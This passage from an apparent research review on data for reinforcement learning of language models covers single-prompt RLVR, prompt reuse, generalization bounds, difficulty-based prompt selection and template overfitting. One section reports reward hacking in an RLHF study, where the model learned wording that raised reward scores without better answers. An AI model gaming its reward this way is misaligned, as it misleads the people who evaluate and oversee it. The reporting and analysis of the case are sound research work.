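| Model | Untrained | 1 problem | 4 problems | 16 problems | 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
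| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.0 | 36.0 | – | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0 | 15.0 | 16.5 | 21.0 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 44.3 | 46.8 | 47.9 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 | – | 19.8 |

Training on one problem gave the small maths model 95% of the gain it got from the full set. The figure was only about 65% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which lacks the extra maths pretraining, and 59% for the distilled DeepSeek model, which had already learned from long worked solutions. The DeepSeek model got worse after about 100 steps on one problem but kept improving for longer on four or sixteen. Llama gained little from any number of problems, and its training was unstable.

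Training on the sixteen highest-ranked problems achieved at least 90% of the full gain in all three models tested with that many. For the 7-billion-parameter model, a random sixteen did worse, with an average of 40.2%. The sixteen-problem result is more useful in practice than the one-problem record because it holds for models with different histories. Wang and colleagues say that their work doesn't make larger datasets useless, and that training on one problem doesn't save computation and may need more of it.

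### Choosing one or two prompts

In two papers from 2026, researchers tried to choose the few prompts better. In *Beyond Variance*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on two problems. With eight rollouts per prompt, they looked for a hard problem that the model solved about once and an easy one that it solved about seven times. GRPO gives rare outcomes the largest advantages, so each update should strongly reinforce the rare success on the hard problem and strongly penalize the rare failure on the easy one.

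They compared this pair with the two problems that had ranked highest by variance. On AIME 2025, a set of hard competition problems, the model solved 22.2% of problems at least once in eight attempts after training on the new pair, and 16.8% after training on the old one. Before training, it solved 21.5%, so most of the difference comes from the old pair lowering the score. The larger dataset, with 1,209 problems, was clearly better for single attempts. It raised accuracy on MATH500 from 45.8% to 76.2%, compared with 65.6% for the new pair and 67.5% for the old pair.

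Training on the new pair did better than training on the full set when the model had many attempts per problem. On AMC23, another competition set, the model trained on the pair solved 97.0% of problems at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 95.6% after training on the full set and 94.9% before training. Training on two prompts seems to have left the model less reliable than training on 1,209 did, but able to solve slightly more problems when given many attempts.

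Pang and colleagues also modified GRPO to weight failures differently from successes before normalization. On the same two prompts, their version scored 22.2% on the AIME measure, compared with 16.3% for standard GRPO. The gap is hard to explain because, by the paper's derivation, the weight almost cancels out once GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The gap might come from another implementation difference or from variation between runs, so it is weak evidence for the method.

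In *One Sample to Rule Them All*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on one problem could improve reasoning in several subjects. They had strong language models write problems that combine physics, chemistry and biology, then picked the one that seemed to need the widest range of mathematical skills. The problem is to calculate how many photons of a given wavelength are needed to break all the hydrogen bonds in a short piece of DNA. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on copies of this problem for 140 steps and tested it on maths, the natural sciences, engineering and other subjects.

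Training on the single problem raised the average score across subjects from 6.4% to 30.8%, while training on two sets of more than a thousand maths problems gave 19.5% and 25.0%. The single problem had almost no advantage in maths (38.3% against 37.2% and 38.0%), so the difference came from the other subjects. The problem's mixed content explains little of the gain, since training on an ordinary prealgebra problem gave 29.2%. Li and colleagues found that models trained on the larger maths sets overfit, as measured by the non-maths tests, while single-problem training was more stable. Wang and colleagues had earlier found a similar effect on easy school science questions. Accuracy rose from 48.0% to 55.8% after training on the geometry problem and fell to 42.2% after training on the 1,209 problems. Their 7,500-problem set raised it to 51.6%, though, so larger maths sets don't always do harm.

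The starting score of 6.4% is below what guessing would score on most multiple-choice tests, which suggests that the untrained model often failed to answer in the required form. Showing it a solved problem in the prompt raised the average to as much as 19.4%, a gain about half as large as that from training. The choice of problem also carried a risk, since a geometry problem raised the average to 23.8% but lowered the maths score from 20.4% to 15.5%.

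The training data gives the answer to the DNA problem as two photons, but the correct answer is three. Breaking the fragment's 30 hydrogen bonds takes 600 kilojoules per mole, and two photons supply only 598.5. The sail problem had a similar flaw. In both cases a response can earn the reward by doing the main steps correctly and rounding loosely at the end, which fits the finding that a nearly correct answer does little harm. This also makes it less likely that these problems work by teaching precise facts.

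### Where overfitting appears

One-problem experiments show that extreme repetition can work, but they don't tell a developer with a few thousand prompts how often to use them. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, varied the reuse factor $\tau$ while keeping the total amount of training fixed:

$$D_{\text{unique}}\times\tau=D_{\text{total}}.$$

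A run with a total of 50,000 prompt uses, for example, could use 50,000 problems once, 2,000 problems 25 times or 500 problems 100 times. Each run drew its own random subset of a large maths collection, with the same spread of difficulty, and went through it from easy to hard on every pass. The researchers measured the error rate on 500 held-out problems from the same source. They ran the experiment on a base model and an instruction-tuned model from the general Qwen2.5 family.

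Tan and colleagues found about the same error rate for every reuse factor up to 25, but clear overfitting at 100. They report no results in between, so repetition could start to hurt anywhere between 25 and 100 in their setting. The result covers only maths and one way of ordering the problems.

The two experiments measured different things, which may explain why one found a limit somewhere below 100 uses per prompt and the other found that a problem kept working after more than 100,000. Tan and colleagues compared repeated prompts with fresh ones at the end of training, whereas Wang and colleagues picked the best checkpoint and did not compare against fresh prompts. Wang and colleagues' run on 1,209 problems stopped improving at around step 1,000, when it had used each problem about 106 times. This roughly agrees with the limit Tan and colleagues found, though the improvement could have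 ended for other reasons.

The models also differed. For the maths-trained Qwen models, a few problems were enough to get most of the gain available from RLVR. The general Qwen2.5-1.5B had more to gain from additional problems and is closer to the models in the scaling study. A reuse factor of up to 25 is therefore a reasonable starting point for maths, but a higher one would need checking on held-out problems.

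### Fast saturation as a sign of memorization

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied whether developers can detect memorization from the training curve. They trained Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on maths, science and graph puzzles, using sets of 8, 32, 64, 512 and 2,048 prompts. They removed any prompts that the model always or never solved in 16 attempts, then drew at random from several levels of difficulty rather than searching for especially good prompts.

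A run saturates at the first step where its average training reward reaches 99% of its highest value in the run. When trained on eight maths problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B saturated at step 302. Its accuracy on MATH500 had risen by 29.7 points by then and rose by at most 1.5 points afterwards. Qwen2.5-1.5B saturated at step 170 with a gain of 32.1 points. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct saturated earliest, at step 55, and had the smallest gain, 10.8 points. Llama needed at least 512 training problems to generalize substantially, while the Qwen models did about as well in maths and science with eight problems as with 2,048.

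When the eight-problem run saturated, the run on the largest set was usually no better. Even for Llama in maths, the difference on in-domain tests was −0.9 points. A larger set thus did little to speed up early learning, but the model could keep learning from it for longer.

Rahman and colleagues looked for memorization more directly by replacing the correct answers to a fraction of 2,048 training prompts with the model's own most common wrong answers. The Qwen models still improved in maths and science when 70% of the training answers were wrong. Llama got worse on the test problems once half the training answers were wrong, but its training reward rose almost as fast as with correct answers, so it was evidently fitting whatever answers it was given. Llama's correct answers in maths also followed from the written steps much less often than Qwen's did, as judged by a language model.

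Varied responses didn't prevent this. Llama's solutions to the training problems differed more in meaning than Qwen's, even after Llama's reward had saturated. But they were no more diverse than Qwen's when the researchers counted only solutions whose reasoning supported the answer. High response diversity on a small prompt set is therefore poor evidence that the model is still learning something useful.

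To test whether earlier training causes the difference, the researchers prepared several versions of the Llama-3.2-3B base model before reinforcement learning. Some had continued pretraining on about 52 billion tokens of maths text. Some had SFT on 43,500 maths prompts, using either full reasoning or only the final solutions. After SFT with full reasoning, the model saturated more slowly during RL and improved on new problems even when RL used just eight problems. Continued pretraining made this improvement much larger. SFT with only the final solutions did not help when RL used eight problems, even after continued pretraining.

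This is good evidence that a model's preparation determines how well it can be trained on a small prompt set, at least for one small model in maths. Whether the models were learning new reasoning before saturation is less certain. Eight science problems raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's MATH500 accuracy by 32.3 points, as much as eight maths problems did. Because the gain hardly depended on the subject, it looks like the general improvement in answering that Wang and colleagues found, much of which was formatting.

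The speed of saturation is also an unreliable sign on its own. Rahman and colleagues class saturation in under 100 steps as rapid, yet the one-problem run with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B saturated before step 100 and kept improving for over a thousand steps. Step counts aren't comparable between studies with different batch sizes, and the model could almost solve the sail problem before training. The entropy bonus in the one-problem run may also matter, since Rahman and colleagues' objective has none. Their practical advice is more reliable: if the training reward has levelled off and held-out scores are flat, more reinforcement learning on the same prompts is unlikely to help.

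### What unique prompts add in theory

Learning theory offers another way to think about repetition, by asking what success on the training prompts proves about new ones. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derived a minimum for a model's average reward on new prompts from the same distribution. Call that average $R$ and the average on the training prompts $\hat R$. For rewards of 0 or 1, the result is that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

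$$R\;\ge\;\hat R-\Big(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2+2\ln C+\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of training prompts, drawn independently from the distribution, and $n$ is the number of rollouts per prompt used to measure $\hat R$. $C$ is the compressed size of the weight change, meaning the number of bits in its shortest description under a chosen code. A change that takes more bits to describe can store more answers to individual prompts, so the bound subtracts more for it.

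The reuse factor doesn't appear in the formula because the bound applies to the final model regardless of how it was trained. Reusing a prompt may raise $\hat R$ but doesn't change $m$. Extra rollouts help only a little. Suppose the weight change compresses to 7,000 bits, $n$ is 64 and $\delta$ is 0.05. With 450,000 prompts, the bound subtracts about 8.3 percentage points. Infinitely many rollouts would reduce this only to 7.4, while four times as many prompts would halve it to about 4.2. With 1,209 prompts, the bound subtracts 160 points, which is more than the whole range of the reward, so it is vacuous.

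For a single prompt, the bound is vacuous even if the weight change takes only one bit to describe. This doesn't contradict the one-problem result, because the bound uses only evidence from the training prompts and doesn't account for what the base model can already do. A capable model that succeeds on one problem may well solve others, but the bound can't guarantee it.

Zhu and colleagues obtained useful lower bounds on the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in maths, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The bounds were 6 to 11 points below the trained model's accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's. Obtaining them required between about 440,000 and 2.5 million prompts, and drastic compression. The researchers trained a teacher model with ordinary RLVR, distilled it into a student with very few trainable parameters, and rounded each of these to one of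 five values. The student kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy, so the guarantee covers a somewhat weaker model than the one RLVR produced. The guarantee also doesn't hold if users' prompts come from a different distribution.

Few developers have that many prompts, but they can get a similar guarantee by keeping some out of training. This guarantee doesn't depend on the size of the weight change, as long as the held-out prompts play no part in producing the model. With 500 held-out prompts, a standard inequality implies with 95% confidence that the true accuracy is at most about 5.5 points below the measured accuracy. This assumes that the held-out prompts are a random sample of the prompts that matter and that the training set contains no copies of them.

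## Does adding more prompts help, and does their difficulty matter?

Adding more prompts does not always improve RLHF. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance started with a million prompts covering maths, coding, creative writing and other tasks. They added five million new ones, mostly from open sources, and trained on all six million. The overall score on their test set was 37.7, the same as after training on the original million. Performance peaked at around step 3,500 and then declined.

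### Why five million prompts didn't help

To find the cause, the researchers looked at the rewards. For most tasks, a reward model compared the response with a reference and gave a score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 meant the two were equally good. For reasoning tasks, the reference was a known correct answer. For other tasks, another reward model chose the best of several responses from the instruction-tuned model as the reference.

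About 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, meaning the model's responses were rated better than even these selected references. The researchers read the responses and found that many of the high-scoring ones were worse than the reference. The model had learned wording patterns that raised the score without improving the answer. This reward hacking was more frequent and more severe at higher scores.

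Shen and colleagues therefore kept only the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts and added them to the original million. They call this method Pre-PPO, after PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm they used. Typical scores differed between domains, so they normalized them within each domain before selecting prompts. They also changed the order of training, starting with coding prompts alone, then adding maths and finally everything else. The code was checked by unit tests, which a model can't easily hack.

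They tried the two changes together on models of about 25 and 150 billion parameters. The table shows overall scores.

| Test set | Model size | Original million prompts | With both changes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1.0 | 25 billion | 37.7 | 38.8 | +1.1 |
| V1.0 | 150 billion | 49.7 | 50.8 | +1.1 |
| V2.0 (harder) | 25 billion | 23.9 | 25.1 | +1.2 |
| V2.0 (harder) | 150 billion | 34.0 | 35.4 | +1.4 |

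V2.0 is the fairer test because the researchers used V1.0 to choose the best checkpoint of each run, though the two sets share some prompts. The larger model gained most in science and maths on V2.0 (3.9 points) and in coding on V1.0 (3.2 points). Both models got slightly worse at language-processing tasks on V1.0. Human evaluators also scored the larger model's new version higher, at 67.6 against 64.4 (p = 0.01), but science and maths was the only one of five categories to improve significantly.

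Most of the improvement came from selecting prompts with Pre-PPO. For the larger model on V2.0, Pre-PPO alone raised the score from 34.0 to 35.1, and training on code and maths first added another 0.3. For the smaller model, Pre-PPO made little difference in the first 2,000 steps. The baseline then levelled off, while the model with the selected prompts kept improving until step 4,000. Training on code and maths first mainly helped in those subjects. With it, the smaller model passed the baseline's best coding score within 1,000 steps.

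Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead of 10% worsened the results. Shen and colleagues conclude that good prompts are scarce. But a low score can mean either that a prompt is hard or that the model hasn't found a way to hack the reward on it, and their selection doesn't separate the two. The study's other results suggest that hacking mattered a great deal. On tasks that a program checked, test scores rose throughout training. On tasks scored by a reward model, they rose until about step 2,800 when there was a known answer, and began to fall after about step 2,100 when there wasn't. The extra prompts probably hurt because the reward was unreliable on them, so the result doesn't show that a million prompts is enough when the reward is reliable.

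### Prompts that provide no signal

RLVR has a more reliable reward, but it can also waste prompts. When the rollouts for a prompt all succeed or all fail, every GRPO advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. Researchers call such prompts "zero-variance prompts".

A set of prompts with uniform difficulty can lose most of its useful prompts as the model improves. Consider two invented sets. In the uniform set, the policy starts with a 50% chance of solving each prompt. The varied set has five groups of equal size, with starting chances of about 1%, 9%, 50%, 91% and 99%. Now suppose that training multiplies the odds of success on every prompt by ten, and later by ten again, so that a 50% chance becomes 91% and then 99%. With eight rollouts per prompt, the expected share of prompts with mixed results is:

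| Prompt set | At the start | Odds 10 times higher | Odds 100 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform difficulty | 99% | 53% | 8% |
| Varied difficulty | 44% | 43% | 32% |

The uniform set is more than twice as useful as the varied set at first, but it ends with only a quarter as many useful prompts. The varied set stays useful longer because the model begins to solve its hard prompts as the easy ones stop being useful. Real training doesn't improve performance equally on every prompt, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern.

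Zero-variance prompts are common. Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, trained two Qwen3 base models on maths and found that such prompts made up between about 30% and 99% of each batch. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the share grew as it learned to solve more of the problems on every attempt. The 8-billion-parameter model had harder problems and initially solved fewer than 5% of them, so most of its early groups contained only failed attempts. Generating rollouts took about half the time of each training step, so these uninformative prompts also take up considerable training time.

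### Discarding, predicting or using them

The best-known remedy is dynamic sampling, which Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *DAPO*. The trainer generates rollouts for more prompts than it needs, discards prompts whose rollouts all get the same result, and continues until the batch is full (512 prompts with 16 rollouts each in their experiments). They trained Qwen2.5-32B on about 17,000 maths problems and added several techniques one at a time. Dynamic sampling, added last, raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 42% to 50%. This was the largest gain of any step, though the order of the additions may have affected its size. In a separate comparison on a baseline setup, dynamic sampling reached the same performance in less time, which suggests that it speeds up training more than it improves the final result.

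Dynamic sampling uses many extra rollouts. When Le and colleagues gave it the same number of rollouts as ordinary GRPO, their larger model averaged 35.1% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 49.9% under GRPO. Dynamic sampling had used many of its rollouts on prompts that it then discarded, so it made fewer updates. With three to five times as many rollouts, it scored 49.6%.

Predicting which prompts will be useful avoids most of this cost. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training*, trained a small model alongside the policy to estimate the policy's success rate $\hat p_x$ on each prompt $x$. It learns from the results on all earlier prompts, so it can estimate the difficulty of a prompt that the policy hasn't tried yet. Their method, GPS, then looks for the batch $B$ that maximizes

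$$\sum_{x\in B}-(\hat p_x-0.5)^2+\lambda\,D(B,B_{\text{prev}}).$$

The first term favours prompts that the policy solves about half the time. The diversity term $D$ sums the distances in meaning between prompts in the batch, and between those prompts and the ones in the previous batch. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much diversity counts.

Qu and colleagues trained two distilled DeepSeek models on 40,300 competition maths problems. The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks and the training time.

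| Selection method | 1.5 billion parameters | Hours | 7 billion parameters | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 54.9% | 16 | 65.5% | 40 |
| Dynamic sampling | 56.5% | 30 | 67.0% | 77 |
| GPS | 56.5% | 16 | 67.4% | 49 |

GPS matched dynamic sampling in much less time and with up to 69% fewer rollouts. It needed 50% to 70% as many steps as uniform sampling to reach the same performance. On Countdown, a game of reaching a target number with simple arithmetic, it improved on uniform sampling by 4.1 to 5.7 points. Removing the diversity term, which left prompts to be chosen by difficulty alone, substantially reduced performance on Countdown.

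Le and colleagues took a third approach and made zero-variance prompts produce an update. Their method, RL-ZVP, rewards every rollout when all are correct and penalizes every rollout when all are wrong. It sets a separate advantage for each token:

$$A_t=\begin{cases}\alpha H_t & \text{if all rollouts are correct,}\\-\alpha\,(\max_k H_k-H_t) & \text{if all are wrong.}\end{cases}$$

$H_t$ is the policy's entropy at token $t$. In correct responses, high-entropy tokens get the largest reward because they often mark a choice between lines of reasoning. In wrong responses, they get the smallest penalty so that the model can still try the same approach again. The constant $\alpha$ keeps the updates small. Prompts with mixed results go through GRPO as usual.

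RL-ZVP improved average accuracy over GRPO by 2.8 points for the smaller model and 5.2 points for the larger one, using the same number of rollouts. The largest gain on a single benchmark was 8.6 points. But the method is sensitive to $\alpha$. On three benchmarks, the smaller model averaged 49.9% with $\alpha=0.1$, 46.8% with 0.05 and 45.8% with 0.3, while GRPO averaged 46.8%. The main comparison also used these benchmarks, so part of the reported gain may come from choosing the $\alpha$ that scored best on them. Giving every token the same reward or penalty removed nearly all of the benefit, lowering the average to 46.9%.

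### Small sets of mixed difficulty

These methods assume a large pool of prompts to choose from. Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Less*, studied what to do with a few hundred. They wrote programs that generate three kinds of problem:

- Counting problems, such as how many numbers from 1 to 100 are even and divisible by 3.
- Graph problems, such as finding the largest set of points with no lines between them.
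- Spatial problems, in which particles move and turn on a grid and the model must work out where they end up.

Ten language models tried each problem once. The researchers classed a problem as easy if at least 67% of the models solved it and as hard if no more than 33% did. They then trained Qwen3-4B on sets of 100, 200 or 500 problems, either all easy or split about equally between easy, medium and hard. Within each of these two kinds of set, the number of training steps was the same for all sizes. The test problems covered all three levels. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

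| Training set | Untrained | 100 problems | 200 problems | 500 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, easy | 31.3 | 21.9 | 40.0 | 44.2 |
| Counting, mixed | 31.3 | 44.2 | 43.4 | 35.5 |
| Graphs, easy | 29.4 | 33.3 | 32.9 | 36.5 |
| Graphs, mixed | 29.4 | 29.1 | 32.7 | 34.0 |
| Spatial, easy | 26.1 | 49.9 | 56.7 | 53.1 |
| Spatial, mixed | 26.1 | 56.6 | 54.3 | 55.7 |

Bauer and colleagues report that mixed difficulty can make training up to five times as sample-efficient, because 100 mixed counting problems gave the same accuracy as 500 easy ones. But across the full table, mixed sets did better in only four of the nine same-size comparisons, and they did worse on graphs every time. Each configuration was run only once. The counting and spatial tests had only 200 questions, so each of those scores has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and several of the differences are too small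 to interpret.

The largest difference, on 100 counting problems, arose because training on the easy set became unstable. The model's reward on held-out easy problems peaked at 0.89 halfway through training and fell to 0.59 by the end. Training on 100 mixed problems stayed stable. Variety may have protected it, but with only one run of each, the difference could be due to chance.

The hard graph problems were often too long to solve within the 2,048-token response limit, so the model ran out of tokens before giving an answer. Between 67% and 73% of responses in the mixed runs contained no readable answer, compared with 59% to 65% in the easy runs. Hard prompts can help only if the model has enough tokens to solve them at least occasionally.

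Larger sets didn't reliably help either. Accuracy on counting fell from 44.2% to 35.5% when the mixed set grew from 100 to 500 problems. Because the number of training steps was fixed, the model practised each of the 500 problems less often. Its reward on held-out problems was still rising when training stopped, so longer training might have reversed the result.

The experiment varied the size of the set independently, but not its diversity or complexity. Harder graph problems, for instance, had more points and different patterns of connection. Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the differences to a single property. The mixed sets also resembled the test more closely, because both contained medium and hard problems. The results support trying a mixed set when data is scarce, but the fivefold figure is a poor basis for planning.

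### Can selecting by difficulty narrow the set?

Selection by difficulty might replace one kind of homogeneity with another. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) makes this objection to dynamic sampling, which it describes as biasing training towards a narrow band of medium difficulty. Suppose the trainer draws prompts from $D$ and the policy solves prompt $x$ with probability $p_x$. By discarding prompts with uniform results, the trainer effectively trains on

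$$D'(x)\;\propto\;D(x)\,\big[1-p_x^G-(1-p_x)^G\big].$$

With 16 rollouts per prompt, dynamic sampling keeps almost every prompt that the policy solves half the time, but only about 15% of prompts that the policy solves 1% or 99% of the time. Ordinary GRPO gets no signal from the discarded groups either, but dynamic sampling replaces them with more prompts of medium difficulty.

Several methods try to avoid this. *Reinforce-Ada* gives hard prompts more rollouts, which makes at least one success more likely. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) raises the sampling temperature based on each prompt's history so that the policy tries more varied responses. This may restore the signal from prompts that had stopped providing one. *DARE* (2026) samples medium-difficulty prompts most often but still includes some easy and hard ones, partly to reduce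 the risk that the model forgets easy skills. An environment can also generate harder prompts as the model improves.

Some evidence suggests that the narrowing is real, but there is less evidence that it does harm. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) selected prompts by their estimated influence on performance and found much lower policy entropy than when training on the full set, which could hinder exploration later in training, according to the paper. Performance also fell when Qu and colleagues removed their diversity term, which supports the objection. Yet dynamic sampling, which has no such term, did better than uniform sampling on their three tests of general and scientific knowledge, averaging 32.7% versus 31.7% for the smaller model and 49.9% versus 47.1% for the larger one. On one of these tests the larger model scored below the 25% expected from guessing,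 so part of the change may reflect how it formatted its answers.

Researchers also disagree about which prompts to drop. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that two maths-trained Qwen models did better after training on easy and medium problems than after training on the full set. In *Table-r1* (2025), which trained a model to answer questions about tables by writing programs, training on the full shuffled set gave slightly better results than training on the easy and medium parts (76.5% against 75.5%). *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Pikus and colleagues in which training on the hardest problems gave the largest gains. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* also reports benefits from giving more weight to prompts that the policy rarely or never solves, especially when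 training from scratch.

The difficulty of the starting pool may explain some of the disagreement. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) tested a filter that favours prompts with a predicted success rate near 50%. The filter raised the share of prompts with mixed results by 8 to 19 points in every setting, but improved accuracy in only some. Where it helped, it had made training easier, raising the average training reward from 0.30–0.39 to 0.43–0.47. When the pool was already fairly easy, the filter shifted training towards harder prompts and generally didn't help. For one small model, aiming at a success rate of 85% worked as well as aiming at 50%, even though it barely changed the share of prompts with mixed results. An increase in that share is therefore not enough to predict a gain in accuracy.

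In the most careful comparison, *DataFlex-RL* (2026) found no reliable benefit from selecting or reweighting prompts. It trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths, logic and science with uniform sampling, four selection methods and four reweighting methods, using the same 12 random seeds for each. Uniform sampling raised the average score by 7.8 points. The best of the eight methods, a difficulty filter, scored 0.08 points higher than uniform sampling, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.67 to 0.82. Another method led after three seeds but fell below uniform sampling after all 12. Gains of one or two points from prompt selection, including those of GPS on maths, therefore need repeated runs to be convincing.

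Choosing prompts by difficulty may still save time. *Prompt replay* (2026) reused prompts of medium difficulty and reached high accuracy sooner than its baseline, but then levelled off and finished with about the same score. Difficulty labels are also unreliable. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) compared two similar definitions of difficulty and found that one removed 5.0% of the usable training signal and the other 27.6%. The resulting models differed by less than a point in accuracy, but five seeds for each were too few to establish that the definitions work equally well.

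The benefit of selecting prompts may also depend on how varied the pool is. *CircuitLens* (2026) ranked problems using signals from the model's internal circuits and compared its selections with random ones. Selection improved results by up to 2.9% on a varied pool of 17,000 maths problems but had no detectable effect on a narrower pool of olympiad problems. For narrow pools, the paper recommends adding more varied prompts before trying to select the best ones.

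## Do models overfit to the template they are trained in?

Most RLVR runs use a single template, even when their questions vary widely. The model may then learn to solve problems well only in that template, which is called template overfitting. Users don't know the training template, and the software that connects a model to tools often uses its own.

### Measuring it in two text games

Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, gave a formal definition and an early measurement. Start with a set of templates that all carry the same information, so that the best possible policy would earn as much with one as with another. Let $J(\pi,T)$ be the average reward of policy $\pi$ when template $T$ surrounds every prompt. A policy trained in template $T_i$ overfits to it if the set contains another template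 $T_j$ for which

$$J(\pi,T_i)\gg J(\pi,T_j).$$

A template that left out the list of possible actions wouldn't belong in the set, since it would make the task harder for any policy. The definition compares the trained model only with itself, so a model can overfit to its template and still beat the untrained model in every other template.

The researchers used two text games. In BabyAI-Text, the model walks through a grid to find an object, using six commands, such as "turn left". In TWC-Medium, it tidies a house by choosing from a list of actions, such as taking a clean mug from the dining table. All four templates gave the goal, the possible actions, what the model could see and what it was carrying. The first put these on separate lines, the second changed their order, the third marked them with tags and the fourth wrote them as running text. The main experiments trained models of 78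 million to 1.3 billion parameters for 500,000 steps, with five random seeds each.

In the household game, training in the first template raised the success of two Flan-T5 models in that template from at most 45% to over 90%. Their success fell by about 30% when the prompt was written as running text. In the grid game, the tagged template caused a similar drop. One model switched back and forth between two actions four times in the tagged template before it proceeded with the task. Larger models also overfit. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model succeeded 90% of the time in its training template and between 72% and 79% in the other three.

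Training caused at least part of this sensitivity. The 780-million-parameter Flan-T5 did about equally well in all four templates of both games before training, but not after training in one template. Most of what it learned still carried over to the other templates, and its average success across all four in the household game rose from 38% to 83%.

Training on all four templates made performance more even across them. The same model's average rose to 87% in the household game, and in the grid game it reached 85%, compared with 63% after training in one template. But it didn't match the peak that single-template training reached in the template it used. Aissi and colleagues think adapting to several templates is harder. The total number of steps was also the same, so the model had only about a quarter as much training in each template.

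They then tested a fifth template, with new section names and a different order, that none of the models had trained on. Training on four templates had reduced the models' dependence on wording but not removed it. The two smaller models trained this way succeeded 77% and 80% of the time on the new template, compared with averages of 88% and 87% on the templates they had trained on.

### Training the model to treat prompts as equivalent

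To find out why, the researchers compared the models' internal representations of prompts. Different situations in the same template had nearly identical representations, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, while the same situation in two different templates had a similarity of only about 0.4 to 0.55. Training on all four templates hardly changed this.

They therefore added a contrastive loss, which pulls some representations together and pushes others apart. Write $z_i(s)$ for the representation of situation $s$ in template $i$, and let $s'$ be a different situation. The loss is

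$$\max\big(0,\;\lVert z_i(s)-z_j(s)\rVert^2-\lVert z_i(s)-z_i(s')\rVert^2+1\big).$$

The contrastive loss reaches zero only when a prompt is closer, by a margin of 1, to the same situation in another template than to a different situation in the same template. The model received rewards only in the first template, but the contrastive loss covered all four.

| Success in the unseen fifth template | Rewards in four templates | Rewards in one, with contrastive loss |
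|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 78 million parameters | 77% | 92% |
| Flan-T5, 780 million parameters | 80% | 86% |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion parameters | 66% | 76% |

The contrastive loss also improved the model's answers to questions about the game. When asked to count objects after reading an account of a household episode, the untrained model was right 9% of the time. Training in one template raised this to 13%, training in four to 25%, and the contrastive loss to 52%. In the grid game, though, the 780-million-parameter model did slightly worse with the contrastive loss than with four templates (82% against 85%). These are small models that choose from short lists of actions, so the results are stronger evidence that models overfit to their template than that the contrastive loss fixes the problem.

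### When a wide question set matters

The template also affects how varied the questions need to be. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, first tested untrained Qwen maths models in three formats: the bare question; Qwen's own chat template, with a request to reason step by step and box the answer; and the DeepSeek-R1 template, which describes a conversation and asks for the reasoning and answer inside tags. The table shows average accuracy on five maths benchmarks.

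| Untrained model | Bare question | Qwen template | R1 template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.1% | 24.2% | 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 38.2% | 26.5% | 0.0% |

The researchers suspect that the pretraining data included questions followed directly by their answers, so that adding any template made the text less like that data. They then trained the smaller model in each format on four sets of questions: 57,000 from varied sources, 12,000 from maths competitions, 8,000 at grade-school level and 2,000 in basic arithmetic.

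With a suitable question set, the model reached about 40% accuracy in every template. In the R1 template, which suited the model worst, accuracy levelled off lower when the question set was narrow. In the Qwen template, training on grade-school questions gave the best final result and nearly doubled accuracy on much harder tests. Liu and colleagues conclude that a wide question set matters when the template and the model are badly matched, because reinforcement learning then has to rebuild abilities that the template disrupted. When they match well, a few easy questions can be enough to bring out abilities the model already has.

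This explanation fits the one-problem experiments, where much of the gain came from learning to finish with a readable answer. It is less certain that coverage made the difference, because the four sets also differed in size and difficulty, and the experiment used only one small model. Still, the result suggests that a study of question variety might find that variety hardly matters with a well-matched template but matters a lot with an unfamiliar one.

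### Mixing templates during RLVR

Lu and colleagues tested whether drawing a random template for each question, a method they call PrAg-PO, improves RLVR on 8,523 competition maths problems. They used 13 templates for two of their models and 35 for a third. Some templates require the reasoning and the answer in separate tags, some set no format, and some start the response with "Let's think step by step". Others require a separate block in which the model checks its work. All the rollouts in a group have the same template, so GRPO still compares responses to the same prompt.

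Each template has its own format reward between 0 and 1, in addition to the reward for a correct answer. A template with four required tags, for example, gives a quarter of a point for each tag that appears exactly once. Templates with no format requirement give every response the full point, which doesn't affect training because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward.

To explain why this might help, the researchers split the gradient for template $k$ into a shared part, which improves reasoning in any template, and a part specific to that template. Averaged over $K$ templates, the gradient is

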